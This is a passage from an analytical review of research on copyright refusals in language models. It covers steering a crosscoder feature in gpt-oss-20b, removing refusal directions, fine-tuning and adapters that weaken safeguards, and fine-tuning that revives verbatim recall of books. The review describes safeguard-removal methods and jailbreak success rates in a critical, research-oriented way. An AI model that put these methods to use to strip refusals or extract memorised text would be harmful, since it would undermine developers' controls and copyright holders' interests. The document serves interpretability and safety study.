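The damage also makes the drop in refusals harder to interpret. An incoherent reply isn't a refusal, so enough damage could lower the refusal ratings by itself. Subtracting a random direction of the same length would have shown how much of the drop came from damage, but Jiralerspong and Bricken report no such test.

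gpt-oss-20b normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in the published refusals it identifies the text as copyrighted during that reasoning. The appendix's longer examples with the feature suppressed contain no reasoning. The researchers may have left it out, but if suppressing the feature stopped the model from reasoning, the refusals may have disappeared because the model skipped its policy check.

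### Turning the feature up

Jiralerspong and Bricken strengthened the feature on another 30 requests, all harmless, such as how to fold a paper airplane or water houseplants. The model began to refuse on copyright grounds, as it did with the sandwich recipe. General damage can't easily explain these refusals. Steering the DeepSeek model with the corresponding feature had almost no effect.

Some replies suggest that the feature represents copyright itself more than refusal. When gpt-oss-20b was asked how photosynthesis works, its reasoning covered whether an explanation might be copyrighted and ended with the conclusion that it could summarise a general concept. It then answered normally. For the houseplant prompt, its reasoning included a reminder not to provide copyrighted text, followed by ordinary advice about watering. The steering was fairly mild in both cases, so stronger steering might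 have produced refusals.

The feature could therefore be a copyright detector that triggers the same refusal signal that harmful requests trigger, like the separate harmfulness direction that Zhao and colleagues found. Suppressing either the detector or the shared signal would then stop copyright refusals.

Jiralerspong and Bricken call the feature a "copyright refusal mechanism", but their results fit a feature that only detects copyright-related content about as well. The passages that activate it most don't show which it is, since they include both text about copyright and models discussing copyrighted content.

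### Is it separate from harm refusal?

Researchers could test this by separately suppressing the copyright feature and removing the general refusal direction, and measuring both kinds of refusal after each change. The table shows which of these tests Jiralerspong and Bricken ran.

| Change to gpt-oss-20b | Copyright refusals | Harm refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress the copyright feature | Fell, along with coherence | Not tested |
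| Remove the general refusal direction | Not tested | Not tested |

If the mechanisms are separate, suppressing the copyright feature should leave harm refusals in place, and removing the refusal direction should leave copyright refusals in place. Jiralerspong and Bricken ran only one of the four tests. They also didn't measure the angle between the copyright feature and a refusal direction, though that alone wouldn't have shown whether the mechanisms are separate.

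Copyright having its own feature is weak evidence that the model refuses copyright requests through a separate mechanism. The 276 flagged features also include ones for hacking, drugs and hate speech, but that doesn't mean gpt-oss-20b has a different mechanism for refusing each. Arditi and colleagues affected refusals on a similar range of topics by removing a single direction, and copyright could be another such topic.

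Other models have several refusal features too. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B and found multiple refusal-related features that respond to different triggers. But these features could all activate the same refusal mechanism, so their existence doesn't show that copyright refusal has a separate one.

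### Exclusive compared with what?

Jiralerspong and Bricken describe the feature as exclusive to gpt-oss-20b, but they compared gpt-oss-20b with only one other model, which readily attempts requests for copyrighted material. If they had chosen a model that refuses these requests, the crosscoder might have placed the feature in the shared part of the dictionary. Llama or Gemma could have a similar feature.

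They also gave the feature an exclusivity score, which measures how poorly its effect carries over to the other model. They trained a separate linear map to translate activations from one model to the other, used it to translate the feature's direction, and steered each model with its version of the direction. Claude rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating. The copyright feature scored 5, the maximum, which means Claude judged that its effects in the two models had nothing in common. However, the models were answering three open-ended prompts, such as "Tell me something", so the score doesn't directly measure refusals of lyrics requests.

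A perfect score also doesn't show that only one of the models can handle a concept. In the comparison of Llama and Qwen, a random sample of features with the maximum score included ones for hiking trails, severe winter weather and leap years, which both models can surely discuss. Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that the other model may handle the same concept without a matching direction for it.

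They also found six pairs of similar features, on subjects such as violence and hacking, in the parts of the crosscoder reserved for gpt-oss-20b and the DeepSeek model. Both models refuse such requests in similar ways, so the crosscoder had probably labelled some shared features as exclusive. The copyright feature is more credible as an exclusive feature because the two models do behave differently when asked for copyrighted text.

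The feature's origin is unknown. Anthropic notes that such behaviour could come from deliberate training or emerge unintentionally from the data. gpt-oss-20b's references to policy look like the result of refusal training, and its offer of a summary resembles what OpenAI's published rules recommend for lyrics. This evidence is circumstantial, and Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about the cause.

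### Would another run find it?

A crosscoder's training starts from a random seed, so two runs on the same models can produce different features. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five of their crosscoders on Llama and Qwen, three with different seeds and two with smaller reserved parts. A broad feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in all five, and one for American exceptionalism appeared in four. The narrower features for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad appeared in only two or three. Jiralerspong and Bricken report no repeat runs for gpt-oss-20b. Copyright refusal is arguably also a narrow behaviour, so a second run might not produce a feature for it, or might produce separate features for songs and books.

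*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that a feature should recur across random seeds before researchers consider it real. It tests transcoders, a related tool that uses activations at one layer to predict those at the next, and finds only about 22,000 stable features in a dictionary of a million. The copyright feature has better support than most features that haven't been replicated, because steering with it changed the model's behaviour in a recognisable way. Another crosscoder might learn different features from the same activations, but adding this direction to gpt-oss-20b should still produce the same effect.

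Whether a crosscoder finds a feature also depends on its design. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) compares several designs on ten models that researchers had trained to show a known behaviour. The new design found a relevant feature in all ten models, an earlier one in six, and two others in five or fewer. So if a crosscoder found no copyright feature in some other model, that would be weak evidence that the model lacks one.

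## Do copyright refusals survive fine-tuning?

The results for fine-tuning are much like those for removing the refusal direction. Copyright scores change little, even when most harm refusals disappear. But the studies report compliance rates or amounts of copied text rather than counts of refusals.

Further training can change whether a model tries to recite a text and how accurately it recalls the text, so a copyright score can rise even if the model refuses as often as before.

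### Training for ordinary purposes

People often fine-tune chat models for specialised jobs, which can accidentally weaken the models' safeguards. In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) studied this problem by fine-tuning a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight chat model, on each of six datasets. Four contained ordinary material: about 52,000 general instructions, 1,131 examples on electrical engineering, 500 on law and 476 on cybersecurity. The other two (A and B below) contained harmful requests with answers, for comparison.

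They tested each copy on 80 HarmBench requests, which they sorted into five categories. Three automated methods searched for wording that would get past the model's safeguards, with five attempts per request. The scores therefore measure resistance to an attack, not how often a model refuses a plain request.

The table gives compliance rates averaged over the three methods, calculated from the paper's separate results for each method. The number of requests in each category is in brackets.

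| Training data | Copyright (21) | Chemicals (12) | Cybercrime (16) | Manipulation (17) | Crime (14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13% | 14% | 42% | 22% | 2% |
| General instructions | 16% | 19% | 42% | 24% | 0% |
| Engineering | 11% | 14% | 46% | 25% | 2% |
| Law | 21% | 14% | 46% | 24% | 0% |
| Cybersecurity | 19% | 11% | 50% | 22% | 2% |
| Harmful set A | 17% | 17% | 69% | 59% | 52% |
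| Harmful set B | 21% | 50% | 90% | 86% | 71% |

Ordinary training changed most scores little. The copy trained on law had seven more successes than the original across all 240 tests, and five of the seven were on copyright requests. These numbers are too small to show that copyright refusals are unusually fragile. A single copyright request changes the score under any one method by 4.8 percentage points, and the same request can count three times, once per method.

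Of the 21 copyright requests, ten ask for song lyrics, ten ask for book passages, and one asks how to download files from The Pirate Bay without getting caught. HarmBench's own copyright requests all ask the model to recite text, so it presumably scores this one as a harm request, where an attempt counts as a success. If the copy trained on law answered the piracy request under all three methods and the original never did, that request would account for three of the five extra successes.

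It is also unclear what counted as success on the other 20. Pandey and colleagues say they scored the outputs with the HarmBench classifier and don't mention the separate text match that HarmBench uses for copyright. If they used the classifier throughout, invented lyrics might have passed. If they used the text match, the scores would have been limited by how much of the text the model had memorised. Llama 3.1 8B had memorised under 3% of most of the modern novels in the earlier tests, so it might not be able to recite any of the ten books. In that case its copyright score couldn't exceed 11 out of 21, or 52%, even if it never refused.

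Pandey and colleagues also tested each copy without any attack, using all 400 HarmBench requests, which cover more than copyright. The effect of ordinary training is clearer in these results. The original complied with 17% of requests, and the four copies with ordinary training complied with between 17% and 17.75%, an increase of at most three requests. More refusals in one category could have hidden fewer in another, but there is no sign that ordinary fine-tuning removed refusals on a large scale. It didn't damage general knowledge either, since all four copies scored within 0.2 points of the original on MMLU.

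These results come from one small model. Pandey and colleagues repeated one of the attacks on Qwen and Falcon models with 7 billion parameters and found similarly small changes after ordinary training, but they report only overall scores for those models.

### Training meant to weaken refusals

Volkov noted in 2024 that all known methods performed poorly on HarmBench's copyright requests. Those methods include more than fine-tuning, and a poor score could result from either refusals or poor recall of the copyrighted text.

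The copies of Llama trained on harmful examples fit the same pattern. Training on set B raised compliance from 2% to 71% on crime and from 22% to 86% on manipulation, but only from 13% to 21% on copyright. The copy trained on law had the same copyright score while still resisting nearly all crime requests. So the model's willingness to cause harm had little to do with what limited its copyright score.

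Copyright wasn't the only category in which compliance barely changed. With set A, compliance on chemicals rose only from 14% to 17%, while compliance on crime rose to 52%. Such a small change is weak evidence that refusals about chemicals have their own internal mechanism, and the same is true for copyright.

Abliterlitics provides a larger copyright sample. Its comparison of versions of Gemma 4 12B includes two adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that a user loads alongside the original model. One, called the narrow adapter here, mainly raised compliance with cybercrime requests, while the other, called the broad adapter, raised it across all harm categories.

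| | Original | Narrow adapter | Broad adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance, copyright (100 requests) | 56% | 38% | 39% |
| Compliance, everything else (300 requests) | 9.3% | 19.0% | 93.0% |
| Compliance, all 400 requests | 21.0% | 23.8% | 79.5% |
| Empty replies | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Replies cut off at the length limit | 58 | 64 | 70 |

The adapters have almost identical copyright scores despite differing widely on harm requests, so, as with Llama, willingness to answer harmful requests doesn't predict the copyright score. Both scored well below the original, by 18 and 17 points. A gap of that size would be significant in a single comparison, but it is smaller than the 20 points or so that seemed safe when comparing many versions. Chance is a less likely explanation because both scores fell by nearly the same amount, but the adapters come from the same maker and may share a flaw.

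The direct edits produced many empty replies, which made their copyright failures hard to interpret. The adapters produced no empty replies, so all their copyright failures (62 and 61) contained some text. That text could be an explicit refusal, a summary, invented lyrics or a failed attempt that repeated itself, and the judge counted all of these as refusals.

In a good share of the failed copyright requests, the model may have tried to comply and failed. Both adapters had more replies cut off at the length limit than failed copyright requests, and a model that could only partly reproduce a song could easily keep generating text until it reached that limit. The published totals don't show how many of the cut-off replies were about copyright.

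Damage to the model's general abilities is a less likely explanation. Neither adapter lost more than 1.8 points on tests of knowledge and reasoning, though these tests don't measure recall of exact wording. The scoring may also have contributed. The judge read the reasoning too, and the original wrote more than twice as much of it per request as either adapter, so it could have earned more points for real song lines that appeared there.

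### Did the training examples cover copyright?

If the fine-tuning examples include requests about hacking and fraud but none for lyrics, the model may learn to answer questions about hacking and fraud but still refuse to provide lyrics. Copyright refusals would then survive because the training examples didn't cover them, whether or not they have a separate mechanism from other refusals.

Fine-tuning can be this selective. The narrow adapter raised compliance with cybercrime requests from 7 to 24 out of 67, but the model still refused every harassment request and all but 2 of the 56 requests about chemical and biological weapons. Copyright refusals could likewise survive fine-tuning that weakens other refusals.

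The Llama results support this less clearly. Pandey and colleagues say set A covers topics such as financial fraud and crime, which fits the large rise in compliance on crime and the small rise on chemicals. But they say set B covers misinformation, fraud and cybercrime, and it raised compliance on chemicals to 50%. Either the effect spread beyond the topics in the examples, or set B contained more topics than their description lists.

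Gaps in the training examples can't fully explain the adapters' results either. If the training had no effect on copyright behavior, the scores should have stayed near 56%, but they dropped below 40%. The scores can't show whether the examples included any copyright requests, because weak recall could hide their effect.

### Recall can come back

Fine-tuning can also change how much text a model reproduces. The main evidence is from *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which measured recall rather than refusal. Most of its experiments used two closed models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one open-weight model, DeepSeek-V3.1. One experiment used a second open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B.

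The researchers fine-tuned each model on one author's books to expand plot summaries into prose. They then gave it summaries of passages from books that were not in the fine-tuning data and compared its output with the real text. They tested 81 copyrighted books. Some tests used a book by the same author as the training books, while others used a model trained on Haruki Murakami and a book by another writer, such as Margaret Atwood or Stephen King.

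These are requests for imitation, and GPT-4o already complied with them before fine-tuning. It followed the summary and wrote its own prose, never copying more than 26 words in a row. So there was no refusal for fine-tuning to remove, and the later increase in copying came from a change in what the model wrote when it complied.

The researchers mainly measured the share of a book's words that appear in the output within a matching run of at least five words, pooled over 100 outputs for each passage. This is much looser than the 50-token coverage used in the tests of base models. GPT-4o averaged 7% before fine-tuning. Afterwards, the three models averaged 35% on books by the author they had trained on and 49% on books by other authors. The two groups contain different books, so the gap doesn't show that training on a different author makes models reproduce more of a book.

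Llama 3.1 405B is the most useful case for open-weight models because Meta published both its base and chat versions. The base model reached 92% on this measure and copied up to 2,680 words in a row. The chat version scored between 10.5% and 24.5%, depending on the book, but between 50% and 80% after training on Murakami. This suggests that the chat version had kept much of the text and Meta's fine-tuning had made it harder to extract.

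*Memorization* (2025) also compared open-weight Llama models by measuring how closely they continued passages from books. It reports that instruction tuning (the training that turns a base model into a chat model) generally suppresses memorised text. But Llama 3.1's chat version came closer to the original than the base models did on two books that Project Gutenberg, a free online library, added after the models' training data ended. Like the Llama 405B experiment, this comparison measured recall and doesn't show how often a model refuses.

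### How much of the revived text is real?

A matching run of five words is weak evidence of memorisation. Researchers usually require at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, to treat a match as memorised. Cooper (2026), who led the base-model tests, argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that the high coverage figures in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* rest on an invalid measurement.

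The summaries may also reveal some of the book's wording. In an example Cooper invented, a summary mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a night-time walk down to the marsh. A model then writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", eight words that match the book by chance. The researchers discount any run of five words that also appears in the summary, but this sentence would still count because it rearranges the summary's words.

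The effect of the length rule is easy to see in DeepSeek-V3.1's results. The table gives those results after the model was trained on other books by the same author.

| Book | Words in runs of five or more | Longest run in one output | Separate runs over 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Never Let Me Go* | 50% | 151 words | 10 |
| *The Remains of the Day* | 47% | 108 words | 24 |
| *Normal People* | 39% | 18 words | 0 |
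| *Freedom* | 36% | 19 words | 0 |
| *Atonement* | 22% | 77 words | 2 |

*Normal People* scores much higher than *Atonement* in the first column, but only *Atonement* has a run long enough to be convincing. The current version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* also breaks the totals down by run length. Runs of five to nine words make up 77% of the covered words in the tests on other authors and 90% in the tests on the same author. Runs of 50 words or more make up 5.6% and 1.7%, respectively.

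In the current version, the researchers also checked for coincidental matches by comparing the models' outputs for one book with an unrelated book. The average score was 11%, so common phrases can't account for most of the 35% and 49%. But this check doesn't measure leaks from the summaries, because the summaries described a different book from the one used for the comparison. In a separate analysis, summaries closer to the original wording didn't lead to longer copied runs. That analysis included only the longest run for each passage, so leaks could still explain many of the short ones.

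Cooper proposes a better test, which is to run the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained. The models can't have memorised these books, so any coverage would have to come from coincidence or from the summaries.

The long verbatim runs are much harder to dispute. DeepSeek reproduced more than 400 consecutive words from Joan Didion's *Slouching Towards Bethlehem*, which no summary could have supplied. Cooper accepts that such runs are genuine and that fine-tuning can make a model reproduce text it memorised earlier. Cooper's co-authors had previously fine-tuned ChatGPT and got it to reproduce pieces of *New York Times* articles.

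The type of training data seems to matter. Models trained on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels reproduced about as much of *The Handmaid's Tale* as models trained on Murakami, while those trained on simple machine-written stories reproduced much less. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* concludes that training on real books restores a model's access to text it has already stored. The contrast is less sharp for DeepSeek, which Cooper points out still copied up to 90 words in a row after training on the machine-written stories. The full baseline before training covers only GPT-4o, so it's hard to tell how much of this copying came from the training.

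Even real recall of this kind might not raise a HarmBench score. The researchers pooled 100 outputs per passage and gave the model a detailed summary each time, far more help than a HarmBench request provides. A 151-word run would also fill only about half of a 300-word window, so it would probably fail the text match unless the surrounding words also closely matched the original.

The results also don't show whether the fine-tuned models would comply with a direct request. Before the training, all three main models refused direct requests for long passages, but the paper's measures after training all count copied words. A model could copy pages of a novel when asked for an imitation and still refuse when asked for the novel by name.
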